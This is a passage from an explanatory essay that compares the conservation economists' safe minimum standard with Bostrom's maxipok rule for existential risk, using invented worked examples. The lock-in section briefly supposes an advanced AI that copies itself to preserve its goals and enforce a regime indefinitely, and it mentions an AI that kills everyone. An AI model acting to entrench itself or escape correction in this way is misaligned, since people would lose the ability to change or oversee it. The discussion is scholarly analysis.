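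The same loss can look negligible or severe depending on the area an analyst chooses. New Mexico's $12.3 million loss would have exceeded one standard deviation if it had all fallen on a county with annual output below about $540 million. In a national total, gains in one place can offset losses in another. California, for example, would have gained from New Mexico's unused water, but the Navajo farmers would not have received that gain.

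Berrens, McKee and Farmer therefore argued in *Incorporating distributional considerations in the safe minimum standard approach* that officials should consider how a cost is distributed before deciding whether it is intolerable. This is a practical version of Hampicke's objection, and compensating the Navajo farmers would be one way to answer it.

### The California condor

Bishop had worked on how to measure and divide such costs before Congress passed the Act. *Conceptual Economic Issues in Conserving the California Condor* (Bishop 1972) defines the cost of leaving a resource in the condor's habitat as the extra cost of getting it elsewhere. If a barrel of oil cost $4 to produce inside the habitat and $7 outside, leaving it there would cost $3, not the full price of the oil.

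He also warned against attributing the full cost of habitat restrictions to the condor, because the same restrictions protected scenery, watersheds and outdoor recreation. Only the additional restrictions needed for the bird counted. If the government would have banned a mine anyway to keep a valley wild, the ban added nothing to the cost of the condor programme. The Colorado economists faced a similar problem when they divided the cost between listing and habitat, but their 10 percent was a judgment based on timing.

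Bishop later estimated the cost of protecting the condor at about $3 million a year, mostly from postponing oil production, but the condor turned out to need more than that. By 1987, only 27 birds were left, and biologists had brought all of them into captivity. A breeding programme has since returned condors to the wild, where lead poisoning from bullet fragments in the carcasses they eat has been a leading cause of death. Postponing oil production would not have prevented this. An economist can calculate the cost of a protective measure correctly and still underestimate the cost of saving the species if biologists have not yet identified the main threat.

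### Changes to the Act's rules in 2026

Officials can also weaken protection without granting an exemption. In July 2026, National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* described four regulatory proposals from the Trump administration. Under them, officials could more readily take economic effects into account, both in choosing which species to protect and in choosing the means. Regulations can change how officials weigh the cost of critical habitat, but only Congress can repeal the Act's ban on considering cost in listing decisions.

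Another change concerns the Act's ban on harming protected animals, which applies to private landowners as well as federal agencies. The government had long counted some habitat destruction as harm. It has now adopted a rule that removes this definition, according to the advocacy group Western Watersheds Project (2026) in *"Go ahead and kill endangered species," says the Trump Administration*. The group also criticises a leaked memo to Fish and Wildlife Service staff, which it says would excuse foreseeable deaths if killing the animals was not the purpose of an activity. Common Dreams' *Conservationists Call Trump's Latest Endangered Species Policy 'All-Out War on America's Wildlife'* (2026) likewise describes the policy as allowing accidental injuries and deaths. In November, Bittel (2026) warned in *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not*, an article for the Natural Resources Defense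 Council, that the administration's latest change put animals from polar bears to bumblebees at great risk.

These are opponents' accounts, and courts may read the rule more narrowly. Federal projects must still avoid jeopardising a listed species unless they have an exemption. But if the critics are right, a private landowner who clears a forest without meaning to kill the owls in it may no longer need a permit, so nobody would have to show that saving the owls cost too much.

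## What does maxipok require, and when is it good advice?

Under maxipok, people acting for humanity as a whole should compare their options by one number, the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. No government seems to have written the rule into law, so there are no cases like the snail darter's to judge it by. People debating it must reason instead about how much the long-term future might be worth and which parts of it anyone can change.

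### From 2002 to 2013

Bostrom introduced maxipok near the end of his 2002 paper, after surveying possible disasters and concluding that any estimate of existential risk below 25 percent would be misguided. He called it "a kind of satisficing rule". Satisficing means settling for something good enough instead of looking for the best. Maxipok is satisficing with respect to outcomes, because all OK outcomes count as equally good, but following it still means making an OK outcome as probable as possible.

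In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that a small change in the chance of humanity settling space matters more than settling it sooner, because so many people could live there. According to Forethought, he concluded that utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) kept the rule almost word for word but narrowed its scope from "moral action", his 2002 wording, to "impersonal moral action". A parent choosing a school for a child is not acting impersonally, so maxipok does not apply. Both papers call it at best a rule of thumb, because people have moral aims besides preventing catastrophe. He wanted it to help people set priorities because he thought altruism was scarce and much of it went to "feel-good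 projects".

The rule can still be demanding where it applies. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom imagined a country that insists on developing unregulated nanotechnology that would soon let anyone build a weapon capable of destroying all life. He thought other states should use force if persuasion failed, though no more than necessary, and perhaps compensate the country's people afterwards. He considered the usual ban on violating a country's sovereignty less important than preventing the destruction of humankind.

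### The four classes of existential catastrophe

To follow maxipok, people need to know which outcomes are not OK. In 2013, Bostrom sorted these outcomes into four classes, which replaced his 2002 classes of "bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers". The new classes depend on technological maturity, which means having close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature.

| Class | What happens | Example |
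|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Civilisation collapses and never recovers, or a stable world regime blocks new technology |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that permanently limits it to a small part of the value it could have achieved | Machines without consciousness replace people |
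| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them for good | Hostile extraterrestrials destroy a flourishing civilisation |

"Humanity" here means intelligent life that began on Earth. People could therefore become a different species without a catastrophe, and permanently preventing such a change might itself be a catastrophe. It is also not a catastrophe if life ends when the universe runs out of usable energy, provided that humanity has achieved much of its potential by then. Bostrom thinks the only thing people today can do about subsequent ruination is help humanity reach maturity in good condition, so in practice someone who follows maxipok works on the other three classes.

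Extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, but calling a future flawed requires a value judgment. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that writers are neither fully clear nor consistent about what counts. Suppose a future achieves 15 percent of the value that was possible. Under maxipok, it counts as no worse than a perfect future if OK outcomes start at 10 percent, but as no better than extinction if they start at 20 percent. The threshold matters little if hardly any likely futures fall near it, and much of the later dispute is about whether that is true.

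Bostrom accepts that people may be badly confused about what is valuable, and he sees this as another reason to avoid catastrophe. He argues that a wiser humanity could find out what is worth pursuing, but only if it survives with its powers and good sense intact. Like the argument for quasi-option value, this is a case for keeping a choice open until people know more.

### The arithmetic of future lives

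The main argument for maxipok is about numbers. Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, that makes at least 10^16 future lives. A cut in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point is a cut of 10^−8, so its expected value is

10^−8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives,

or a hundred times the value of saving a million people. Bostrom says "at least" because the estimate ignores space travel. If future minds run on computers throughout the reachable universe, his lower bound rises to 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

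He assumes for simplicity that people's lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. He says these assumptions could be relaxed, but relaxing them changes the result a great deal. Someone who cares only about the 8 billion people alive today would value the same cut in risk at about 80 lives. Someone who discounts future lives at 3 percent a year would value it at about three lives, because ten million lives a year for a billion years would then have a present value of only about 330 million lives.

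Other moral views give reasons to prevent extinction that do not depend on this arithmetic. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a project that the human race shares. Bostrom adds that people may have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them, and that most people would probably favour preventing a catastrophe if they thought about it carefully. These views support spending a good deal on prevention, but they do not show that it should come before every other impartial aim. Bostrom says that its priority may vary substantially between moral theories.

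The arithmetic is also of little help in choosing what to do. Hardly anyone can tell whether a given project changes existential risk by one part in a hundred million, or even in which direction. Bostrom remarks that saving a billion lives would almost certainly alter existential risk, for better or worse, and that this side effect would matter more than the lives saved. If so, the same uncertainty applies to almost everything people do, including projects meant to reduce existential risk.

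He does offer some help with judging probabilities. Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their calculation contains a serious mistake. If the danger would be one in a thousand given such a mistake, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Someone who follows maxipok would therefore do more good by checking the calculation than by making a safe-looking experiment slightly safer.

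### Why maxipok is not maximin

Maxipok is about avoiding the worst, but it differs from maximin. Bostrom rejects maximin because nobody can eliminate existential risk completely. For example, a change in the vacuum of space that began in a distant galaxy a billion years ago could reach Earth at any moment and destroy it. The worst outcome of every option is therefore extinction. Under maximin, people should then choose whichever option would be most enjoyable if extinction were about to happen, which Bostrom says would mean that everyone should start partying.

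Suppose a government can spend $10 billion on vaccines, which would lower the chance of extinction from 2 percent to 1 percent, or on a world festival. In the worst case, everyone dies under either option, but people would enjoy the festival before they died. Maximin therefore recommends the festival. Maxipok recommends the vaccines, because they raise the chance of an OK outcome from 98 to 99 percent.

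A defender of maximin could reply that planners should ignore disasters that no choice can affect, such as the change in the vacuum. This would help if the vaccines eliminated the risk of a fatal pandemic, but they leave a 1 percent risk, so extinction is still the worst outcome the government can influence under either option. Most practical safety work makes the worst outcome less likely, and under maximin that doesn't count in an option's favor.

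### The world-government case

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) accepted that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important but denied that reducing existential risk must be the best way to improve it. Many other actions might also affect that potential, and Bostrom's argument is not a reason to favor reducing existential risk over them.

In January 2026, Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi developed this objection in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with the value of a catastrophe set at zero. An option is then worth *P* × *K*. If *x* is the action and *b* is a baseline in which people waste the time or money they could have spent, the impact of the action is

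*P*<sub>x</sub>*K*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>*K*<sub>b</sub> = (*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>)*K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>x</sub>(*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>).

They call the first term on the right the existential impact, since it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The other term is the trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if humanity avoids catastrophe. Maxipok is based only on the existential impact.

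In their example, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5 percent less valuable at all later times. If the future under the baseline is worth 1, their formula gives

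(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

The world government lowers the future's value by 4 percent, but it is the right choice under maxipok because it raises the chance of an OK outcome.

The result depends on the danger passing after one century. If the weapons kept posing a 1 percent risk in every later century, humanity's chance of surviving without a world government would fall to about 94 percent after six centuries. If most of the future's value lies beyond that point, a guaranteed 95 percent of the value would then be better than a 94 percent chance of all of it. The example still shows that maxipok can approve a harmful action, but a real government would need to know how long the threat would last before rejecting the plan.

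People can also use the formula to judge when it is safe to ignore trajectory impact. When risks are low, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth about as much as raising the future's value by one percent. Maxipok is a good guide to mapping asteroids, which Bostrom recommended in 2002, because mapping slightly lowers the risk of extinction and hardly affects how people will govern themselves. It is a poor guide to designing a world government, because the side effects on values and institutions could easily outweigh the reduction in risk.

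### Dichotomy

Suppose instead that the world government has a 5 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that destroys almost all value, and otherwise does no harm. The expected loss is still 5 percent, but it now counts under maxipok because the tyranny is an existential catastrophe. The plan lowers the chance of an OK outcome from 99 to 95 percent, so maxipok rules it out. Maxipok gives good advice here because every future is either worth about as much as it could be or nearly worthless.

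MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the claim that likely futures form two clusters, one with almost no value and one with very high value, and that nothing people do can move a future outside them. They also restate maxipok as the claim, which can be true or false, that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action with 90 percent of the greatest possible overall impact would need about 88 percent of the greatest possible existential impact. Dichotomy supports this version of maxipok if people can change the chance of catastrophe and if differences within each cluster are small compared with the gap between the clusters.

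Bostrom had already conceded part of the point in a reply to Beckstead. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. He also mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time.

That idea is one of three arguments for Dichotomy that MacAskill and Assadi examine. Nobody seems to have published a full-length reply to their case, but readers have responded to parts of it. Much of that discussion took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, in response to a summary called *Against Maxipok*.

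#### Convergence on good values

A civilisation that is good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value might keep improving until it achieved 90 percent. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. Their counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls everything. The dictator might learn what is right and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

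Even selfish people will do good once they are rich enough, according to one economic argument. The argument assumes that each extra dollar a man spends on himself matters less to him than the one before, while each dollar he gives to a good cause matters as much as the last. Once he has met his own needs, he gives everything else to the cause, even if he cares about it only a little. A civilisation with the resources of many stars would then spend nearly all of those resources on moral aims.

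MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires don't fade in this way. A person may want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. Many people may each want to be the richest, and no amount of wealth can satisfy them all. People who do spend their fortunes on moral aims may be mistaken about morality and, for example, build endless temples to a favoured god.

One commenter on *Against Maxipok* answers that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than some particular thing they believe is right, should tend to agree as they share evidence. The commenter admits that this does not apply when one person simply wants to help chickens and another simply wants to help cows. People who want to do whatever is right could also agree on something false. A universe whose people all share the same mistake might be worth very little, and a small improvement in moral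 understanding before they settled on it could be worth a great deal.

#### Bounded value

Dichotomy could also be true if there is a limit to how good the world can be. Suppose the value of a future with *n* trillion good lives is *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A future with 1,000 trillion lives is worth 0.999, and one with 100 trillion is worth 0.990. A civilisation could then waste nine-tenths of its opportunities and lose less than 1 percent of the value, so almost any flourishing future would be close to the best.

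MacAskill and Assadi find it intuitive that there is a limit to how good the future can be. They imagine a hundred billion very happy people living in peace on a restored Earth or in space, and doubt that anyone should give this up for a 0.1 percent chance of something better and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. But the limit supports maxipok only if it is in a fairly narrow range. If it is too high, many futures will fall well short of it, and if it is too low, the present world is already close to it and saving the future would add little.

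A limit on total value also makes today's choices depend on how many people have lived elsewhere. In the same example, if alien civilisations already contained a million trillion good lives, adding 1,000 trillion human lives would do almost ten times as much good as adding 100 trillion. Wasting nine-tenths of humanity's opportunities would then again be a serious loss.

Suffering creates another difficulty, because even if happiness has a limit, a world of tortured beings seems to get much worse when it is ten times larger. If value has no lower limit, futures could range from slightly bad to extremely bad, and making a terrible future less terrible could be the best thing to do. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, and one good world might already be near the upper limit while suffering grows with every system. In that case, MacAskill and Assadi calculate, even a one-in-10^22 chance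 of the worst future would make human survival bad on balance, so this version of bounded value supports extinction rather than maxipok.

One commenter thinks such futures are unlikely because people whose lives were not worth living could end them. The commenter makes an exception for beings created to suffer as a threat against people who care about them. This argument depends on sufferers being free and able to choose death. Farm animals are not, and a regime indifferent to suffering might not let people choose it either.

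#### A few best uses of resources

The remaining argument for Dichotomy allows value to grow without limit. Perhaps one use of matter and energy produces thousands of times more value than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical good "valorium". A civilisation that produced it would be so valuable that any other would be nearly worthless by comparison.

They warn against arguing for this on the grounds that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Most arrangements are not working cars either, but General Motors is still likely to make cars. Valorium should instead be compared with the things future people would plausibly choose to make.

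The evidence is thin, even if only pleasure and pain matter. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a gamble with a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9 percent chance of ten neutral years. Anyone who prefers the guarantee seems to believe that the best possible experience is less than a thousand times better than the best they have had. But people may be unable to imagine the best possible experience, since they did not evolve to be as happy as possible. MacAskill and Assadi leave the question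 open.

#### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space. If one group makes valorium with 30 percent of the resources and the others make something nearly worthless, the future has about 30 percent of its potential value. That share could be any percentage, so the value of the future varies continuously. MacAskill and Assadi think people could affect the division, for example by slightly increasing the influence of better moral views before anyone settles space. That would improve the future without preventing an existential catastrophe.

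A commenter on *Against Maxipok* replies that extreme division might support Dichotomy instead. If millions of groups settle space, their differences will average out, and the total value will be much the same in every future where humanity survives. The most important aim is then to survive until the division. This is plausible if the groups differ independently. But one early decision, such as a law on whether people may own conscious computer programs, could affect them all and change the average.

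MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that nobody knows which of these theories is right. Someone who gives some credence to a world with two clusters and some to a world where value varies smoothly must give some probability to many intermediate futures. A supporter of Dichotomy could answer that the best futures may be far better if Dichotomy is true, so Dichotomy should count for more even if it is less likely. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning favours ever more extreme theories, because one that makes the best future ten billion times better would outweigh one that makes it a thousand times better. The expected value could then grow without limit, which would make the comparison useless.

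### Lock-in

Maxipok could still be good advice if only an existential catastrophe had permanent effects. The effects of world wars, dictatorships and changes in moral values might all fade over millions of years, as the effects of most events have so far. MacAskill and Assadi answer that this argument would support a different rule: maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from humanity survives. That rule would not recommend work on keeping AI under control, because an AI that killed everyone could still carry on a civilisation that humans began.

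They also expect some changes to last. Lock-in happens when a civilisation enters a state that it is extremely unlikely to leave, and they think it is at least as likely this century as extinction. An advanced AI that enforces a constitution could cause it. Human officials die and change their minds, but an AI could store copies of itself in many places and compare them to check that its goals had not changed. Space settlement could also cause lock-in, because if distance makes a star system easy to defend, whoever arrives first may keep it forever.

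Even a temporary advantage could become permanent. A dictator who seizes power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and during those twenty acquire an AI that keeps the regime in power indefinitely.

One commenter doubts that AI would preserve values so well. An AI that keeps learning about the world may come to understand its concepts differently, which could change what it does even if its stated goals stay the same. If it sometimes acts at random, that may also give a society a chance to escape. These are reasons to doubt that a lock-in would last for billions of years, but even one that lasted only a million years would affect far more people than have ever lived.

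Since a lock-in may be moderately bad without being a catastrophe, MacAskill and Assadi recommend trying to delay or improve it. Governments could put expiry dates in major treaties, or ban claims to resources in space until people have had time to think. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* summarises the proposed alternative to maxipok as a focus on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. These include existential risks, the rights of digital minds, and the balance of power between democracies and dictatorships.

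### Is there a better rule of thumb?

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objects that one failure cannot refute a rule of thumb, which should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. On this view, MacAskill and Assadi have refuted a much stronger claim than Bostrom made, and they have shown that better actions exist but have not given people a reliable way to find them.

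That is a fair reading of Bostrom's caveats. But he also said that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration in impersonal action, and the commenter accepts that Bostrom sometimes supported the stronger claim. A rule that people use to set priorities for a whole field also needs to work in the most important cases, such as the design of a world government.

The same commenter proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that predictably lead away from the best futures may leave less than a tenth of the value and so would be existential catastrophes. Maxipok would then usually give the right answer, though a universe divided equally between good and bad groups would be an exception. Whether the weaker claim is true depends on the same questions about convergence and the best uses of resources, but it needs to hold only for most lock-ins.

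Maxipok also has a political advantage. Another commenter points out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent. People who try to improve lock-in may therefore end up trying to impose their own values on everyone. MacAskill and Assadi suggest delaying lock-in and dispersing power, which partly addresses this worry because rival governments can support both without agreeing on a final goal.

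A reader of Forethought's summary objects that people may not know how to reduce existential risk, which is a problem for both sides. The reader's example is the choice between slowing AI development and pressing ahead in the hope of making AI safe before someone less careful builds it. Someone who cannot tell which option raises *P* cannot apply maxipok. The grand-challenges approach is even harder to apply because it needs estimates of both *P* and *K*. A reasonable compromise is to use maxipok to find promising projects and then check each one for large, lasting effects on power, values or institutions.

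### Thorstad's objection

All of these arguments assume that humanity will have a very long future if it survives the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this assumption is a problem for people who think existential risk is high. If the risk stays high, humanity will probably not last long even if it gets through this century, so making this century safer gains much less than Bostrom's arithmetic suggests.

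A simple model shows why. Suppose each century is worth *v* if humanity survives it, and the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected value of the future for people who survive this century, counting this century too, is

*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*/*r*.

A risk of 20 percent per century gives an expected future of five centuries. With a billion people living in each century, that is 5 billion lives instead of 10^16. Bostrom's cut of one millionth of a percentage point in this century's risk is then worth 50 lives, not 100 million. Even removing this century's entire risk would gain *r* × *v*/*r* = *v*, where *r* is the risk per century and *v* is the value of one century, so the gain is the same whatever the size of the risk.

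The usual reply is that the danger may be temporary. Bostrom had already given reasons to expect it to fall after technological maturity. Once people live in many self-sufficient space colonies, a disaster on one planet cannot kill everyone. Fewer dangerous technologies will remain to be discovered, and a much more intelligent civilisation should be better at foreseeing threats and coordinating against them.

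This reply works only if the danger falls soon and very far. If the risk is 20 percent this century and next, then disappears for the rest of Earth's billion habitable years, the same tiny cut is worth about 80 million lives. If the danger lasts for fifty more centuries after this one, the cut is worth only about 1,500 lives. If the risk falls after the next century but settles at one in a thousand per century, the cut is worth about 8,000 lives.

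Bostrom also gives a reason why the danger might not pass by itself. He compares inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, which stands for an invention that lets almost anyone cause enormous destruction and has no effective defence. If people keep drawing without better global coordination, they risk drawing the black ball. His optimism about a mature civilisation therefore depends on solving the coordination problem first, and *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that some solutions, such as a strong world government, could also do permanent damage.

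In MacAskill and Assadi's formula, a shorter expected future lowers *K*, which reduces the trajectory impact as well as the existential impact. Thorstad's argument therefore does not show that people should work on trajectory change instead. It does make projects that help people now, such as treating disease, more attractive compared with both. Lasting reductions in risk also lose less of their value than temporary ones. For people who survive this century, halving the risk in every century from 20 to 10 percent raises the expected future from five centuries to ten.

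If the danger never passes, humanity would almost certainly die out before achieving its potential whatever anyone did, so every option would have nearly the same tiny chance of an OK outcome. One policy might give people 500 more centuries and another only five, but both would count as failures under maxipok. Someone who doubts that the danger is temporary should therefore also consider how long humanity would last under each option, and how well people would live in that time.

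## How do the two rules differ in structure?

Both rules judge options by the chance of an irreversible loss. The safe minimum standard requires that chance to be low enough, and the options that qualify are then compared on cost. Maxipok requires the chance to be as low as possible, and cost matters only if it affects that chance.

### The rules as decision problems

Let *p* be the probability that an option leads to the irreversible loss, and *c* its cost to people now living. Bishop's version of the safe minimum standard then becomes:

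choose the option with the lowest *c* among those with *p* ≤ *α*, provided that *c* ≤ *c*<sub>max</sub>.

Here *α* is the highest risk that counts as safe, and *c*<sub>max</sub> is the cost above which the cost clause applies. Maxipok is shorter:

choose the option with the lowest *p*.

Bostrom stated maxipok in terms of probability, but the probability threshold *α* in the safe minimum standard is a reconstruction. Ciriacy-Wantrup defined his standard by physical conditions, such as the size of a fish stock. Bishop and Scott give the reconstruction some support, remarking in a note that no species is ever sure to survive and that in practice a society meets the standard when survival has a "very high probability". But they give no figure and reject expected values, so *α* only separates options that are safe enough from those that aren't.

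### Roy's and Telser's criteria

Economists who study investment had described rules of both forms by 1955. A. D. Roy's article "Safety First and the Holding of Assets" appeared in Econometrica (1952), in the same year as Ciriacy-Wantrup's book. Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, offered an alternative. Watts, Atwood and colleagues (1989), in *Safety First Programming*, write the two criteria in a common notation, where *z* is income and *g* is the level the decision-maker is afraid of falling below:

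- Roy: minimise Pr(*z* < *g*).
- Telser: maximise expected income, subject to Pr(*z* < *g*) ≤ *α*.

Roy's criterion has the form of maxipok, and Telser's is close to the safe minimum standard. Watts and colleagues apply Telser's to the example of a farmer who wants an income of at least $95,000. The best plan has an expected income of $161,088 if the farmer accepts a 20 percent chance of falling short, $158,232 at 10 percent, and $154,074 at zero. Going from a 20 percent chance to none therefore costs about 4 percent of expected income. A farmer following Telser could decide that a 10 percent chance was safe enough, while one following Roy would choose complete safety whatever it cost.

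Telser's criterion differs from Bishop's rule in two ways. It sets no ceiling on the income a farmer may have to give up, so a farmer who can meet the limit must do so whatever the loss. Expected income also includes the disastrous years, so the farmer has to estimate income in those years, whereas Bishop's measure of cost leaves out the unknown value of the species.

Minimising the chance of disaster can mean taking a gamble. Suppose a farmer needs $1,000 to keep his land. His usual rice brings in $900 every year, and a new variety brings in $1,500 or $300 with equal probability. Roy's criterion favours the new variety, because he is certain to lose his land with the usual one. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, similarly notes that desperation can make a new technology the less risky choice for the very poor. By the same logic, maxipok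 would favour a wild gamble if the present course were almost certain to end in catastrophe.

### One choice under five rules

Suppose cheap laboratory equipment will soon let small groups make a virus that could kill everyone. The world's governments have three options. Option A is to change nothing. Option B is to screen every order for synthetic DNA and stockpile vaccines. Option C is to close most biology laboratories and put the rest under a world authority with wide powers over everyone. If humanity survives, C also makes the future 5 percent less valuable, as the world government does in Forethought's example.

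The costs in the table are shares of the present value of all future world income, and the governments pay them over the next few decades. All the figures are invented.

| Option | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Cost (%) | Cost plus expected loss (%) | Expected long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.900 |
| B | 0.98 | 3 | 3.4 | 0.980 |
| C | 0.985 | 30 | 30.3 | 0.936 |

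**Cost-benefit analysis** favours A. Suppose the virus would strike in 54 years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, income after that date makes up about 20 percent of the present value of all future income, so an economist who counts only income would value the loss from human extinction at 20 percent of that total. A's 10 percent risk then amounts to an expected loss of 2 percent, less than the cost of B. If the virus would strike within about 33 years, the loss from extinction would exceed 37.5 percent and B would be best. C would beat B only if that loss were valued at more than 54 times all future income, which is impossible if only income counts.

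**The safe minimum standard** favours B if governments require a 0.97 chance of avoiding catastrophe and cap the cost at 10 percent of income. Only B and C meet the safety requirement, and B is cheaper and costs less than the cap.

**Maxipok** favours C. The extra half a percentage point of safety decides the matter, although it costs another 27 percent of income.

**Expected long-run value** favours B. The last column of the table shows the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the future that follows, as in MacAskill and Assadi's formula. It treats a few decades of expense as negligible.

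**Strict precaution** forbids all three, since even C leaves a 1.5 percent chance of catastrophe. Governments must choose one, so the rule gives no guidance.

The safe minimum standard and expected long-run value both favour B, but for unrelated reasons. The standard favours B because it is safe enough and cheaper than C, whereas expected long-run value favours B because C does lasting harm. Without that harm, C would have a long-run value of 0.985, the highest of the options, but the standard would still favour B.

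### When safety costs more than the ceiling

Now suppose that B costs 12 percent of income instead of 3 percent. Only the verdict under the safe minimum standard changes. No option qualifies any longer, because B and C cost too much and A is too dangerous. Cost-benefit analysis still favours A, maxipok still favours C, expected long-run value still favours B, and strict precaution still forbids every option.

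The cost clause releases the governments from choosing a safe option, but Bishop's rule does not specify what they should choose instead. If they go back to cost-benefit analysis, they choose A. A rise in B's cost from just below the ceiling to just above it can therefore increase the risk they accept from 2 percent to 10 percent. The special inquiry that Randall and Farmer propose would make the governments think hard at this point, but it would not settle which option to choose.

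Roumasset describes a rule called lexicographic safety first. A farmer treats all techniques with a risk below *α* as equally safe and picks the one with the highest expected profit. If no technique is safe enough, the farmer picks the least risky. Governments could adapt this rule by first ruling out any option above their cost ceiling. Suppose they could also screen only the largest DNA suppliers, which would cost 8 percent and give a 0.95 chance of avoiding catastrophe. That falls short of the standard, but they would choose it because it is the least risky option they are willing to pay for. Under cost-benefit analysis they would still choose A, because partial screening costs 9 percent in total when the expected loss is included.

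Without a fallback like Roumasset's, a stricter standard can make people less safe. If governments raise the required chance from 0.97 to 0.981 at the original costs, B no longer qualifies, and C qualifies but costs three times the ceiling. If the governments then turn to cost-benefit analysis, they choose A instead of B, and the risk rises from 2 percent to 10 percent.

Adding a lucrative but dangerous option can have the same effect, because Bishop measures the cost of protection by the development benefits that society gives up. Suppose a biotechnology boom would raise income by 8 percent but carry a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Compared with the boom, B costs 11 percent, which is over the ceiling, although B itself has not changed. Cost-benefit analysis would now favour the boom, because its expected loss of 8 percent equals its gain, while A still has an expected loss of 2 percent.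 Minimax regret has a related weakness, but maxipok does not, since a new option can't change how dangerous the others are. Governments could avoid the problem by measuring cost against what people have now, so that forgoing a dangerous windfall would not count as a sacrifice. This would depart from Bishop's formula, but it seems to fit his concern with how much the present generation can fairly give up.

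### Fixed limits and implicit prices

Fixed limits cause these sudden switches. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, shows that a fixed cap on the probability of ruin conflicts with expected utility theory, because no gain in wealth can make up for even the slightest increase above the cap. With a cap of 3 percent and a ceiling of 10 percent, governments might spend a tenth of all income to reduce a risk from 3.01 percent to 3 percent, and nothing to reduce it further. Maxipok is peculiar in a different way, because governments following it would pay any price for any reduction.

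Arzac uses a theorem by the economist Harry Markowitz to show that an investor who cares only about expected wealth and the chance of ruin, and who accepts the axioms of expected utility, must treat ruin as a fixed penalty. The investor multiplies the penalty by the chance of ruin and subtracts the result from expected wealth. The economist who priced extinction at 20 percent of income treated extinction the same way.

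A government that chooses B acts as if the penalty were somewhere between 37.5 percent and 5,400 percent of all future income. People could therefore agree on B even if they disagreed greatly about what the human future is worth. This is a practical advantage of the safe minimum standard, at least when one option is much safer than doing nothing and much cheaper than the safest option.

Arzac recommends finding the best choice for every possible cap before settling on one. In the example, moving from A to B costs about 0.4 percent of income for each percentage point of risk removed, and moving from B to C costs 54 percent. Under Bishop and Scott's soft constraint, people also see what safety costs before they decide whether to pay for it.

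The safe minimum standard is also less sensitive than maxipok to small errors about individual options, but more sensitive to an error that affects them all. Suppose each estimate could be off by half a percentage point in either direction. B still has at least a 0.975 chance of avoiding catastrophe, so it meets the standard, but B might be safer than C, and the choice under maxipok would then be B. Now suppose scientists have underestimated the danger of the virus, and catastrophe is three percentage points more likely under every option. B and C both fall below the standard, but C is still the safest, so the choice under maxipok does not change.

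### The loss, the decision-maker and the stopping point

| | Safe minimum standard | Maxipok |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A condition to meet | The quantity to maximise |
| What people must know about probability | Which options are safe enough | Which option is safest |
| Loss | A particular resource | Humanity's long-term potential |
| Who acts | Usually a government | Anyone acting for humanity as a whole |
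| Role of cost | Decides between safe options and can override the standard | Matters only if it changes the risk |
| Once risk is low | People turn to other aims | People keep reducing it |

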